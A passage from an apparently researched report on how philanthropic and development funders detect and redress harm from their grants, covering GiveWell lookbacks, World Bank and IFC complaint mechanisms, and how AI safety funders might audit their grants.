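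The September lookback had estimated that the grant averted about 1,900 deaths in 2022 and 2023, assuming 3.7 million users a year. With 2 million users, the same arithmetic would give about 1,000.

GiveWell decided not to renew its funding in Uganda and Malawi. Evidence Action's *Following the evidence even when it's hard* announced that the charity would leave Malawi and keep 55% of its reach in Uganda, with a 24-month transition. GiveWell thinks it should have paid for independent checks earlier, and its recent water grants all include outside surveys.

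### Looking for trouble in Congo

For its lookback on bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, GiveWell tried to measure the effect on deaths directly. Net campaigns reached the provinces at different times, so it compared children born shortly before a campaign with those born shortly after. GiveWell's *Behind the Analysis* reports that the campaigns cut the risk of death by about a quarter, close to the figure already in GiveWell's model.

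GiveWell also paid for interviews in five provinces. A program director explained in GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) that the organization gave priority to places where campaigns had run into trouble. The interviewers heard about fraud, people turning nets into rafts, and distributors giving extra nets to people they knew.

Looking in the worst places is a good way to learn what can go wrong, but it would take a random sample to estimate how many nets nationwide don't end up where they should. GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, said the level of problems was in line with what GiveWell had already assumed, which is reassuring if it was true even in places chosen for their problems.

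### Correcting the correction

GiveWell soon had to correct its first lookbacks. On July 9, 2025, it announced that its $120 million for New Incentives had averted or would avert about 27,000 deaths. Twelve days later, it found a mistake in how it had calculated the cost of averting a death and raised its estimate to about 45,000 deaths.

GiveWell also decided that its presentation had been misleading. The $120 million included unspent money for infants New Incentives hadn't yet enrolled, so it was too early to look back on the results. The revised post covers only the initial $17 million grant, and a note at the end explains both changes.

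An outside reader had questioned the estimate too. *Sanity check*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that 27,000 deaths was about twice the plausible number. A GiveWell researcher replied that the post had counted only the 1.5 million children enrolled in 2023, while the estimate covered about 6.3 million children enrolled from 2020 to 2026. With that number, the reader's method would give an upper limit of about 60,000 deaths. The reader accepted this. GiveWell's corrected figure is not far below that limit, which rests on assumptions the reader deliberately made generous.

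### Do the lookbacks record harm?

GiveWell's lookbacks on its past grants mention harm only in passing. They cover how many people a grant reached, what it cost, how many deaths it averted and whether GiveWell would make it again, but have no regular section on people the program made worse off.

GiveWell's forecasts had the same gap. When it made the dispenser grant, it assigned probabilities to 13 predictions about matters such as government approval, installations, uptake, cost-effectiveness and opportunities to expand. Seven came true, slightly fewer than its average confidence of 65% implied. None of the 13 was about damage, so checking them could not have revealed any damage.

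GiveWell's lookback on vitamin A has the clearest sign of possible harm. Helen Keller entered the Nigerian states of Akwa Ibom and Ekiti but soon left because GiveWell's new estimates put both below its funding threshold. The state governments were unhappy, and Helen Keller says they immediately reported that fewer children were getting supplements, though GiveWell hasn't verified this.

As with the mentoring charity's exit, this was harmful only if coverage fell below what it would have been without the charity. Before Helen Keller arrived, between 17% and 30% of children in Akwa Ibom were getting supplements. A survey after the exit could have shown whether coverage had fallen below that level, although other changes in the state might also have affected the figure. GiveWell responded by planning for longer exits, which is sensible whether or not this one did harm.

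GiveWell's lookback on New Incentives reports a similar worry. Some Nigerian federal officials fear that vaccination will fall if the payments stop, because parents will have lost their own motivation. GiveWell's deduction for new states, discussed earlier, reflects this concern, but GiveWell calls it speculative and hadn't spoken to the skeptical officials.

The dispenser lookback records no harm to users, but GiveWell hadn't asked local officials or other charities how the program was going when it published the lookback. The interviews in Congo came closer to a search for harm, but the questions GiveWell describes were about whether households had received nets, whether they used them and, if not, why. Those questions are unlikely to reveal harm to neighbors, such as the damage to fish stocks that GiveWell's estimates left out.

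GiveWell also keeps a public list of its own mistakes, with more than 40 entries as of November 2025. They include spreadsheet errors, slow publication, a breach of donors' expectations about privacy and a failure to account for people who would have got help elsewhere. GiveWell chose mistakes that bear on its decisions and on how much donors can rely on its work. None of the headings is about people a program hurt. This may be because its programs hurt very few people, but it would be useful to know whether anyone had checked.

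### Why bad news stays private

Even so, GiveWell publishes far more about its disappointments than most funders do. In *Benchmarking Foundation Evaluation Practices* (2016), the Center for Effective Philanthropy and the Center for Evaluation Innovation surveyed staff responsible for evaluation at larger, mostly American foundations. Only 14% said their foundation shared its evaluation findings with the general public "quite a bit" or "a lot." That figure covers evaluations of every kind, so the share that regularly publish unfavorable ones is probably lower. The survey is ten years old, and practice may have improved since.

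Foundations have little to gain from publishing bad results. Other funders can avoid repeating the mistake, but the embarrassment falls on the foundation that publishes. The staff who chose the grant may worry about their careers. The charity that received it may lose other donors, even if most of its work is good, and future applicants may be less frank with a funder that publishes its grantees' failures.

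A foundation may look foolish if it admits that a program achieved nothing, but admitting that the program hurt people is riskier because it may bring lawsuits, political attacks and demands for compensation. This could explain why foundations publish more about shortfalls than about harm, although they would also do so if shortfalls were simply more common. An outside historian wrote the best-known account of one old and severe case, the harm done by foundation-backed population programs in India.

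Funders seem to find it easier to admit a predecessor's mistakes. Hewlett's neighborhood and marketplace programs, Irvine's after-school program and the Northwest Area Foundation's partnerships each began under one president, and the critical account appeared under another. Four cases can't prove much, particularly as presidents change fairly often and these programs were long. GiveWell is an exception, because Hassenfeld led it both when it made the grants and when it looked back on them.

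Funders can also soften an account before anyone outside reads it. Staff at New Incentives and Helen Keller reviewed the lookbacks on their own programs before publication. Such a review helps catch factual errors, and a grantee that expects fair treatment is more likely to share its data. It also gives the grantee a chance to argue against an unwelcome conclusion. GPEI's evaluators posted a draft for public comment, so readers can compare it with the final version to see which criticisms the evaluators toned down.

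## Where can people harmed by a funded project complain, and do they get redress?

A funder that publishes its own mistakes still decides where to look for them. The World Bank and some other public funders also have complaint mechanisms that let people who think a project has harmed them ask for an investigation. Investigators often agree with the people who complain, but most complaints end without a remedy.

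### From the Narmada dam to the Inspection Panel

In 1985 the World Bank began financing the Sardar Sarovar dam and its canals on India's Narmada River. According to the University of Kassel's *Origin and Tasks*, opponents said the work would displace 300,000 people, most of them from indigenous groups, without adequate compensation. A local protest movement won support abroad, and in 1991 the Bank agreed to its first independent review, led by Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme.

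Morse's team reported in 1992 that the Bank had broken its own rules, and advised it to step back from the project, which the Bank was reluctant to do. That September, opponents of the dam took out a full-page advertisement in the Financial Times, The Washington Post and The New York Times. The Bank's funding ended in 1993, after it had provided about $280 million.

An internal review, also from 1992, criticized the Bank's "approval culture", in which staff cared more about getting loans approved than about how the projects turned out. In 1993 the Bank's board created the Inspection Panel to take complaints from people affected by its projects. Eveline Herfkens, then the Dutch director on the board, said in a history published by the Panel (2018) that after Narmada "there was no way to avoid" it.

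### How a complaint to the Panel works

The Panel's three members report to the board and are independent of the Bank's management. They investigate whether the Bank followed its own policies, and don't judge the borrowing government.

At least two people with a shared concern can file a complaint with the Panel, or a local organization can file it for them. They must first have raised the problem with Bank staff, and they must plausibly claim that the Bank broke one of its policies and that this has seriously harmed them or is likely to. Under a 1999 clarification, the Panel must compare people's situation with what it would have been without the project, so a broken promise of new jobs doesn't count as harm by itself.

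Management responds to the complaint, and the Panel decides whether it is eligible and recommends whether to investigate. The board must then approve any investigation. According to the Inspection Panel's *Mandate and Procedures*, the complainants and the borrower can instead choose mediation, which a separate Dispute Resolution Service has offered since 2020. If they don't, the Panel visits the site, interviews people, reads the Bank's files and reports to the board. Management proposes an action plan in response.

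The Panel can't stop a project or order anyone to pay compensation. The board can approve the action plan or ask for a better one, but the borrowing government often has to carry it out.

Some people with serious losses have no case, because a complaint depends on the Bank having broken its own rules. Suppose a new road floods a farm. The farmer has a good complaint if Bank policy required a drainage study and staff skipped it. But if staff did the study properly and it turned out to be wrong, the Bank may not have broken any rule, even though the damage is the same.

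By May 2026 the Panel had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries, according to Global Issues' *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). That is about six a year, though the Bank has a huge number of projects. The count could be low because few projects hurt people, or because most of the people hurt haven't heard of the Panel.

### The ombudsman for private projects

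The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, lends to companies and buys shares in them. Since 1999, people affected by these companies have been able to complain to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), which also covers MIGA, the Group's insurer of foreign investments. A complaint must concern an environmental or social problem with an active project and come from someone the problem affects or may affect.

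CAO mediates between the complainant and the company if both agree. Otherwise its investigators can examine whether the IFC followed its own policies and whether any breach is related to the harm. IFC managers then write an action plan for the board to approve, and CAO monitors what the managers do.

According to CAO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), CAO received 45 complaints in the year to June 2025 and ruled on 39 of them, accepting 12. It rejected the other 27, but 18 of those repeated earlier complaints about the same projects. In Togo, mediation over a port expansion restored the livelihoods of 90 people.

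Investigations have been less successful. The IFC put 88% of CAO's recommendations into its action plans, but had fully carried out only 17% of its commitments on individual projects. That share should rise as newer plans progress. Complaining can also be dangerous. 48% of the year's cases involved concerns about threats or reprisals, mostly from the company, the authorities or both.

### Abuse at Bridge schools in Kenya

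Bridge International Academies was Africa's largest chain of low-cost private schools. The IFC invested $13.5 million in its parent company in 2013 and 2016. When the IFC first invested, Bridge had 211 schools in Kenya with about 57,000 pupils.

In February 2020, CAO staff were in Kenya investigating a different complaint about Bridge when residents told them that two teachers had sexually abused 15 children. CAO's head opened a case without waiting for a complaint from the victims. In October 2023, the investigators finished their report, finding that the IFC had failed to address the risk of abuse before and after investing, and had known of 23 incidents. All but one took place while the IFC was supposed to be supervising its investment. The IFC had sold its direct stake in 2022, which presumably left it with much less influence over the company.

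Critics accuse the IFC of obstructing the case. Bank Information Center's *What does the Bridge Academies case show* reports that the IFC and Bridge signed a non-disclosure agreement shortly after CAO found evidence of abuse, and calls this an attempted cover-up. Inclusive Development International's *Kenya* cites reports that IFC managers interfered with the investigation. Both organizations campaign for people harmed by development projects. The IFC largely accepted CAO's findings, and the World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, told staff that "protocols were not followed, and children were hurt."

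CAO recommended a claims process through which survivors could get counseling, health care, legal help and, where appropriate, money. The Intercept (2024) reported that the IFC rejected direct payments and agreed to fund services for survivors instead. The IFC's draft response to another Bridge investigation also left out compensation, and the board postponed a vote on it after the article appeared.

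Accountability Counsel's *IFC Response to Child Sexual Abuse Investigation Fails Survivors; Evades Responsibility* objected that the services did not distinguish between Bridge pupils and other abused children. Open services have an advantage, since nobody has to prove where the abuse happened. But they also mean the IFC could run a good program that reaches very few of the children its investment put at risk.

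By July 2025 the IFC had designed a three-year program costing $12 million, nearly as much as it had invested in Bridge. According to CAO's *Second Compliance Monitoring Report* (2026), the IFC expected the program to start in May 2026 but missed that date. An advisory committee of experts warned that the program might help the Bridge survivors less because the IFC hadn't expressed regret, but the IFC didn't change the design.

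Four former pupils who complained in 2023 began receiving separate support in 2025. At first they got a different counselor every time they phoned. When they asked for help earning a living, staff told them to write business plans but gave them little guidance, and three months later they had heard nothing back. Three of them attended a one-day course on managing money and then received grants of about $309 each. The fourth had given up her education to support her family and had a job with no days off, so she missed both the course and the grant. CAO rated the support "Not Effective."

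### A remedy policy and a rejected finding

In April 2025 the IFC adopted a general policy on remedies, the first by a major development finance institution, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Enabling remedy strategies for the effective implementation of IFC's interim Remedial Action* (2026). The policy is a three-year interim approach that covers preventing harm, preparing for it, giving people access to a remedy and contributing to that remedy.

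The IFC will mostly help its clients and others remedy harm. It can propose paying for remedies itself, but it considers this legally, financially and operationally risky, according to ResponsibleUs' *World Bank unveils new framework to prevent, address harm from development projects*. This leaves a gap in redress when the client has no money or, as with Bridge, the IFC has already sold its stake.

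A dispute over microfinance in Cambodia has since raised doubts about the whole system. CAO found that the IFC had broken its own safeguard policies by backing lenders that collected debts aggressively, but the IFC's board rejected that finding in June 2026. *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (Dooley, 2026) reported that CAO's head, Janine Ferretti, resigned the day after the board announced its response. Her term was due to end in mid-2026, but many saw the timing as a protest. Bank Information Center's *BIC’s Statement on the World Bank Group Board’s Interference with Independent Accountability* argues that the decision freed IFC managers from having to plan any remedy for harms such as lost land and hunger.

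This board also oversees the IFC's investments, so it was ruling on a complaint about its own institution. A board can still have good reasons to disagree with an investigator.

The same month, the World Bank (2026) announced that it would merge the Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and CAO into a single office to make them more effective. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) reports that civil society groups worry about the new office's independence, and that the Bank had not yet written the policy framework for the merger. In July the Panel's chair, Ibrahim Pam, also became acting head of CAO.

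### Can people sue instead?

In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, people living near the Tata Mundra power plant in Gujarat, India, sued the IFC in American courts. The IFC had helped finance the plant, which the residents said had badly damaged their environment. They argued that the IFC had negligently failed to enforce the environmental conditions of its loan.

The IFC replied that it was immune from such lawsuits. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that international organizations have only the limited immunity that foreign governments have, as Cleary Gottlieb's *The Scope of Immunity for International Organizations Comes Under Scrutiny Again* (2021) explains. A foreign government can be sued over some of its commercial activity in the United States, so the ruling seemed to give people harmed by IFC projects a way to sue.

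But the villagers still lost. A lower court ruled that the core of their case lay outside the United States, so the commercial activity exception to immunity didn't apply. Jones Day's *D.C. Circuit Holds International Finance Corporation Immune From Suit* (2021) describes how the appeals court then decided that the core wasn't the IFC's lending decisions in Washington. In April 2022, the Supreme Court declined to hear a second appeal. No American court decided whether the plant had harmed anyone or whether the IFC had been negligent.

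The 2019 ruling still allows some lawsuits against international organizations. But most development projects that cause harm do so in the country where they operate, so the people harmed will probably face the same obstacle.

### How many complaints lead to a remedy?

Accountability Counsel, a nonprofit that helps communities use these mechanisms, has tracked what happens to complaints. Its undated summary, *Do Accountability Mechanisms Remediate Harm?*, has figures for each stage:

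| Stage reached | Complaints | Share of closed complaints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed | 1,897 | 100% |
| Found eligible | 710 | 37% |
| Investigation report or mediated agreement | 495 | 26% |
| Funder or company made a commitment | 260 | 14% |
| Some remedial action taken | 155 | 8% |

Most complaints fail at the first stage. Nearly half of the complaints that do produce a report or agreement end without any commitment, and 40% of those that end with a commitment have led to no remedial action.

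The organization's fuller study, *Accountability in action or inaction?*, covers all 2,270 complaints filed with 16 mechanisms through 2022. The results are slightly better, with 15% of closed complaints leading to a commitment and 10% to at least one completed commitment. Among eligible complaints, the shares were 46% and 31%.

The low overall rate partly reflects duplicate complaints and complaints about matters these offices don't cover, so the rate for eligible complaints is a fairer measure of what the offices achieve. That rate is 31%, but it probably still overstates what they achieve. Completing one commitment out of several is enough to count, and a commitment can be a change in the funder's procedures that does nothing for the person who complained. For the Inspection Panel, the evidence of remedial action comes from the Bank's own management, and in most cases nobody has checked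 it independently.

Because nobody knows how many harmed people never complain, these figures can't show what share of all harmed people get redress. That share is probably much smaller than 31%.

### The African demands over AGRA

The 16 mechanisms in the study belong to development banks, government agencies and other public institutions. None belongs to a private foundation, although a study of development finance might not have included one. Some foundations have hotlines for reporting fraud or misconduct, but they don't usually use them to investigate whether their own strategies hurt people. The conservation charity WWF isn't a foundation, but it did appoint an ombudsperson to take complaints about its projects after reports that rangers it supported had abused villagers.

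People who think a foundation has harmed them usually have to campaign instead of filing a complaint. In 2006 the Gates Foundation and others founded the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa, now called AGRA, to raise harvests with commercial seeds and fertilizer. Religious leaders organized by the Southern African Faith Communities' Environment Institute (SAFCEI) wrote to the Gates Foundation in 2021, asking it to stop funding such programs. Food Tank reported that they had received no acknowledgment or reply two months later.

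The African faith leaders (2024) went further that August and demanded reparations for ecological and social damage. They wanted donors to make amends by supporting agroecology, which relies less on synthetic chemicals, according to Devex's *African groups want ‘reparations’ for Green Revolution’s shortcomings*. More than 600 faith leaders backed a renewed letter in 2025. The signatories said they had still received no adequate response, the Mail & Guardian reported. Neither the Gates Foundation nor AGRA seems to have publicly answered the demand for reparations.

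The campaigners' evidence of harm is weak. SAFCEI (2025) states that donors spent over $1 billion without improving yields or small farmers' incomes, which would be a failure rather than a harm. It also states that hunger rose by 31% in AGRA's focus countries, but doesn't compare this with what would have happened without AGRA. If the 31% refers to the number of hungry people, population growth alone could explain it, since a population growing by 2.7% a year is 31% larger after about ten years.

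But some farmers may well have been harmed, for example by borrowing to buy fertilizer that didn't pay for itself. If those farmers complained, an office like CAO could investigate who advised them, what they borrowed, and whether anyone had warned them of the risk. It would be much less useful for deciding whether Africa should farm with fertilizer or agroecology. The faith leaders might not be eligible to complain unless they represented particular farmers.

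### Should foundations have complaint offices?

The Bridge case is the best argument for complaint offices. The IFC had received reports of abuse and failed to act properly, but CAO learned of the abuse from residents and pursued it. The IFC then reviewed about 2,000 active investments for similar risks and drew up corrective plans for some of them, including other private schools. This one case may have protected children in places the investigators never visited, though the IFC hasn't given CAO enough detail to judge the plans.

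Foundations also face less outside pressure than the World Bank, whose government owners can demand changes. Wenar's argument that donors should answer to the people they affect therefore applies to foundations at least as strongly. Foundations don't have the IFC's immunity from lawsuits, but a farmer in Malawi probably couldn't pay for a case in Seattle or prove that a particular grant caused their losses.

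Funders can reasonably object to the money and staff time a complaints office requires. A foundation with five employees can't run its own ombudsman, and answering weak complaints takes charities away from their work. Foundations could share an office, as the German, Dutch and French development finance institutions DEG, FMO and Proparco do, and limit it to complaints about grants that directly affect people's homes, health, safety or income.

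It may also be unfair to hold a foundation responsible when it provided only 5% of a charity's budget and had no say in the project. Investigators could ask what the foundation knew and what it could have changed. But they would need written standards to judge the foundation against, and a foundation without any would have to adopt some first. The prospect of being investigated might also lead funders to avoid risky places, leaving people there without help they need, though there is little evidence on how often this happens.

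A more basic limitation is that people complain about harm they can see and trace to a project. Almost half of eligible complaints to CAO from mid-2019 to mid-2025 involved land, and 38% involved lost livelihoods. The Filipino parents whose children were stunted would have had no reason to suspect their neighbors' cash program, so a complaint office can't replace evaluation.

There is still a good case for trying such an office, especially at foundations that fund schools, clinics or conservation in poor countries. It would need a budget for remedies, because the existing offices are much better at identifying failures than at getting them fixed. It would also need the right to publish its findings without the board's permission, because many foundation boards include the donor or the donor's family, who may find it even harder than the IFC's directors did to accept that their money hurt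 people.

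## What could an audit of AI safety grants borrow from this practice?

AI safety funders mostly pay for research, training and policy work. If one of their grants speeds up the development of dangerous AI, nobody loses a house or a job because of it, so a complaint office would seldom hear about the harm, and someone has to look for it. Several of these funders accept that their grants could do damage, but they report little in their published reviews about whether any did.

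### How AI safety funders check their grants

The sums have grown quickly. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its spending on technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give money in the field, estimates each funder's total, partly by guesswork:

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
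| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | 1 |

Coefficient Giving warned in March that its AI spending might not increase dramatically in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns a large stake in OpenAI, and one of the company's founders leads the foundation's work on AI risks. The foundation would therefore have a conflict of interest in any audit of whether its grants had helped AI companies.

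Coefficient Giving's staff forecast how likely a grant is to succeed and then track those forecasts. Tracking would reveal harm only if someone had made a forecast about it, and none of GiveWell's 13 predictions about chlorine dispensers concerned harm. In his letter, Coefficient Giving's chief executive describes the organization's record through its biggest wins and says he wants it to keep staffing light and avoid becoming too cautious as it grows.

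The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 small grants after 2017, worth almost $35 million, according to EA Funds, the organization that ran it. One of its managers told donors that the fund couldn't promise to do more good than harm. The manager doubted that any work on the long-term future was more than about 60 or 70% likely to be positive, and named faster AI progress as the most obvious way for a grant to backfire. The fund hadn't tracked harmful grants well enough to list its ten worst, though it was working on this. Another manager said the fund had commissioned some retrospective evaluation but was unhappy with the results. We don't know why, so we can't tell whether the evaluators did poor work or the grants were too hard to judge.

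The fund did publish some second thoughts. Its report on 327 grants from 2022 and early 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes a manager's notes on $200,000 for a forecasting website. The manager felt very good about the grant in March 2022 and was more confused about its value by June 2023. Such notes are honest, but they record one person's changing opinion and don't identify what evidence would settle whether the grant was valuable.

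The Long-Term Future Fund announced in 2026 that it was closing. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the fund's managers thought their other work was more valuable, and that their more unusual grants created legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, has promised quarterly reports that include an impact assessment, with the first due before the end of 2026. EA Funds expects most of the new fund's grants to "return little or nothing", which leaves out grants that do harm.

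Manifund gives AI safety experts their own budgets to distribute. Richardson's *What makes a good "regrant"?* reviews three of Manifund's favorite grants and three that fitted the program less well. One of the latter was $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, to pilot a new benchmark (a standard test of what AI models can do). Richardson thought the grant might have sped up AI development, because companies can train their models on tasks that a benchmark scores. The proposal was confidential, so Richardson couldn't say how likely this was. Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, added that they weren't calling any of the three grants bad. Richardson suspected harm but didn't establish it, and funders in this field seldom publish even a suspicion of harm about a named grant.

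Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that a few successes can prove the value of the whole program. Its main example is the $143,000 that Manifund gave in 2023 to Timaeus, a research group that later merged with another and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that the grant would now be worth $7.6 million if it had been an investment, more than the $5.2 million the program has cost so far. But a grantee's later fundraising is a poor test of whether the grant did harm, since a group that made AI more dangerous could attract money just as easily. Open Philanthropy's disputed 2017 grant to OpenAI would also count as a major success by this measure.

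None of these reviews was an independent audit that counted harms. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the AI safety training program MATS, wrote on Manifund that he knew of very little public impact analysis of AI safety organizations.

Some critics also object to how funders choose grants. The head of an advocacy group that several funders had turned down complained that they score applications informally, if at all, and gave him no figures or benchmarks. He wanted written criteria with points for each, as many other foundations use. He had an obvious grievance, but the rejection letters he published contain no scores. The Long-Term Future Fund gave each application a single score from −5 to +5, so evaluators could at least mark a project as harmful. A more detailed scoresheet would draw attention to harm only if harm were one of the items on it.

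### The closest model: medicine supply in Tanzania

Between 2016 and 2022, GiveWell recommended about $13 million for a charity called Results for Development to improve the supply of amoxicillin tablets in Tanzania's government clinics. The tablets treat pneumonia in children. The charity bought the drug itself at first, and later mostly advised the health ministry on forecasting demand and finding suppliers.

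In much AI policy work, too, a grantee tries to get a government to act when it might have acted anyway. Tanzanian officials, for example, had asked for help because they already wanted more amoxicillin, as GiveWell's Adam Salisbury explained in one of its webinars.

The evaluators couldn't observe Tanzania without the program, so they asked the same clinics about medicines that the program hadn't targeted. These figures from GiveWell show the share of clinics with each medicine in stock:

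| Medicine | March 2017 | May 2020 | March 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amoxicillin tablets (targeted) | 48% | 80% | 90% |
| Co-trimoxazole, another antibiotic | 73% | 70% | 92% |
| Malaria tablets | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Zinc and rehydration salts, packed together | No data | 69% | 59% |
| Iron and folic acid | No data | 76% | 90% |
| Injectable penicillin | No data | 84% | 90% |
| Paracetamol | No data | 62% | 99% |

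GiveWell concludes that amoxicillin generally improved faster than the other medicines, and takes this as some evidence that the program worked. Amoxicillin clearly did improve faster from 2017 to 2020, when it gained 32 percentage points and the two comparison drugs with data lost a few points. But the charity was buying the tablets in those years. From 2020 to 2022, when more of its work was advice, amoxicillin gained 10 points while co-trimoxazole gained 22, iron and folic acid 14, and paracetamol 37. The comparison therefore gives the least support to the advice, which is the part of the program most like AI policy work.

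Results for Development told GiveWell that zinc and rehydration salts had some of the features of a good comparison, such as having lost their outside funding at the same time as amoxicillin. This comparison also makes the program look best. GiveWell admits that it should have chosen a comparison drug before seeing the data. It adds that the ministry might have let stocks of the combined packs fall because clinics can give zinc and salts separately.

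The program could also have caused the fall in zinc supplies. If officials neglected zinc because the program had turned their attention to amoxicillin, some children with diarrhea would have gone without treatment, and the comparison would count that harm as evidence of the program's success. The stock figures can't show whether this happened or whether there was an ordinary shortage.

GiveWell's staff also interviewed the ministry's chief pharmacist, without the charity present. The ministry used to forecast demand for amoxicillin from the amount that clinics had handed out, which is less than demand whenever clinics run out. The charity helped it add data on population and disease, and the new forecast was 35% higher. The pharmacist confirmed that the charity had helped with forecasting, and said it had later helped with HIV, malaria and tuberculosis medicines too. He may have wanted to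 be polite about a donor, but he described a specific change that someone else could check.

GiveWell's best guess is that the grants were nine times as cost-effective as its benchmark, with a range of 2 to 13 times, compared with the five times it estimated when it made them. It started its surveys only after the first shipment arrived, because it thought delaying a scarce medicine to measure stocks would be unethical. An AI funder would rarely have that reason to put off measurement until after a grant had begun.

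An evaluator of AI policy grants could copy this design. If a grantee wants a safety clause in a bill, the evaluator could name in advance several similar clauses that no grantee will work on, see which pass, and interview legislative staff afterwards. This could show that the grantee had influence without showing whether the influence helped. People who worry about AI disagree about which laws would make it safer, whereas more amoxicillin in clinics is plainly good for children with pneumonia.

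### Why AI grants are harder to audit

Auditors can sometimes find a comparison group for the people and organizations that receive grants, but not for the final outcome, because AI development, like India's sterilization campaign, happens only once.

The harm would also be spread across nearly everyone. In a world of about 8 billion people, a grant that raised the chance of human extinction by one in a million would cause about 8,000 deaths on average. Yet it would almost certainly cause no deaths, and no survey could detect the extra risk.

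AI companies also hold much of the relevant evidence, whereas anyone could check egg prices at a Philippine market. An evaluator can read a published safety paper, but only the company knows whether its engineers used the paper to build a stronger model.

### Which tools carry over?

The easiest thing to borrow is a written harm hypothesis, which is one line of a dark logic model describing who could be worse off, how it would happen and what evidence would show it. People in the field can already list many ways a safety grant could backfire. For example, research may make commercial models more useful, or modest safety improvements may encourage a company to take bigger risks. Coefficient Giving's staff already think about the worst case, so they would mainly need to write it down in a form that someone can check.

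The hypothesis should describe an event, such as an AI company using a grantee's benchmark to train its models within two years, separately from how bad that event would be. Richardson thinks faster AI progress makes a catastrophe more likely but acknowledges significant disagreement about this. People who disagree can still check whether the company used the benchmark. The advice to look at trials of similar programs doesn't carry over well, because AI safety has nothing like the long record of trials in crime prevention.

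Independent evaluators would be as useful here as they were in finding the missing chlorine users. They could check where trainees went to work or whether a policy group met the officials it says it met. It would be harder to find evaluators who understand the research and are also independent, because the field is small and many of its experts receive money from these funders or hope to. Coefficient Giving's chief executive mentions in his letter that his wife works at MATS, which his organization funds. Disclosing such ties is good practice, but an auditor should have none. A funder could pair a technical specialist with an experienced evaluator from another field, and pay both in advance so that an unwelcome finding can't reduce their pay.

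Rejected applicants are a promising and underused source of evidence. The Long-Term Future Fund used to approve applications whose average score passed a threshold, which for years was between 2.0 and 2.5. Applicants just above and just below that line should be fairly similar, like the Philippine municipalities on either side of the poverty threshold. In 2022 and early 2023 the fund approved half of the applications that survived an initial screening, so it must have records on hundreds of people it turned down. A researcher could compare the two groups to see whether the grants led people into AI safety, into building more powerful models, or into neither. Some rejected applicants will have found money elsewhere, which would make the grants' effect look smaller.

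People at AI companies are another source. An engineer who could say that a grantee's paper saved the team six months is in much the same position as the Tanzanian pharmacist, except that a confidentiality agreement may prevent the engineer from saying so.

Several funders already publish grant databases, and they could add a public column for harm. It would need at least four entries: harm found, looked for but not found, looked for with no clear answer, and not looked for. Otherwise an empty cell could mean any of the last three, the same ambiguity that "no harms reported" creates in medical journals.

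A funder will have to leave some grants out of the column. In the period Bergal and colleagues covered, 52 grantees asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, which totaled $1.41 million. Some findings could also be dangerous to publish, because an entry explaining exactly how a safety method made models more powerful would draw attention to that method. A funder could report such cases only as totals, as EA Funds plans to do for its private grants.

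Stopping rules would work for grants that a funder pays in installments, such as support for a training program that takes a new group every year, but not for a paper that is already online. They also have to rely on early warning signs, since stopping after a catastrophe would be too late. According to Richardson, OpenAI commissioned an earlier Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath, and had sole access to it except for a portion held back for testing. A funder could agree with a benchmark's makers to withhold the second payment if they give one AI company that kind of access.

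A complaint channel would carry over least well. The World Bank's Inspection Panel requires complainants to claim serious harm, and hardly anyone could plausibly claim that from a tiny increase in the risk from AI. The channel would still be worth having for harm that people can see, such as harassment at a training program or the misuse of participants' data. To cover larger harms, it would have to accept evidence from people who aren't victims, such as a grantee's employees, as CAO did when it opened the Bridge case.

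### A worked audit

Suppose a funder gives $3 million to a new program that will train 100 people in AI safety research (all figures here are invented). Before paying, the funder writes down its main harm hypothesis, which is that some trainees will use their new skills to get jobs they wouldn't otherwise have had, making AI models more capable. Its staff think there is a 30% chance that the program will add ten or more people to such jobs. They agree not to fund a second group if at least ten more people in the trainee group than in the comparison group have these jobs.

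The program picks 200 applicants it would be happy to teach and fills its 100 places by lottery. MATS admits 4 to 7% of its applicants, so a popular program should have enough good candidates. An outside evaluator follows all 200 for three years, using public profiles and short paid interviews, and classifies their jobs without knowing who got a place.

| Job after three years | Trainees | Applicants who lost the draw | Difference (95% interval) |
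| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety, outside AI companies | 30 | 25 | +5 (−7 to +17) |
| AI safety, inside AI companies | 25 | 10 | +15 (+5 to +25) |
| Making AI models more capable | 18 | 12 | +6 (−4 to +16) |
| Something else | 27 | 53 | −26 (−39 to −13) |

The program could truthfully advertise that 55 of its 100 graduates work in AI safety, but it added only 20, because 35 of the applicants who lost the draw do too. Coefficient Giving's letter repeats a similar claim, that over 80% of MATS alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. MATS may well deserve much of the credit, but the percentage doesn't measure how many alumni would have done so anyway.

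The program also seems to have put six more people into making models more capable. The interval runs from four fewer to 16 more, so the evaluator can't rule out that the program had no effect on these jobs, or even kept people out of them. The result doesn't trigger the stopping rule. The rule would end the program about 2 times in 100 if it truly had no effect on these jobs, and only a little more than half the time if it truly added ten people.

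Estimating how much danger these jobs add takes guesswork. Suppose 20,000 people worldwide do this kind of work, and AI progress is proportional to their number. Six more people would then speed it up by 0.03%, or a little under three hours per year. If the program's graduates are five times as productive as the average worker, the full interval runs from slowing AI progress by about nine hours a year to speeding it up by about a day and a half. The effect would be smaller if the companies would otherwise have hired someone almost as good.

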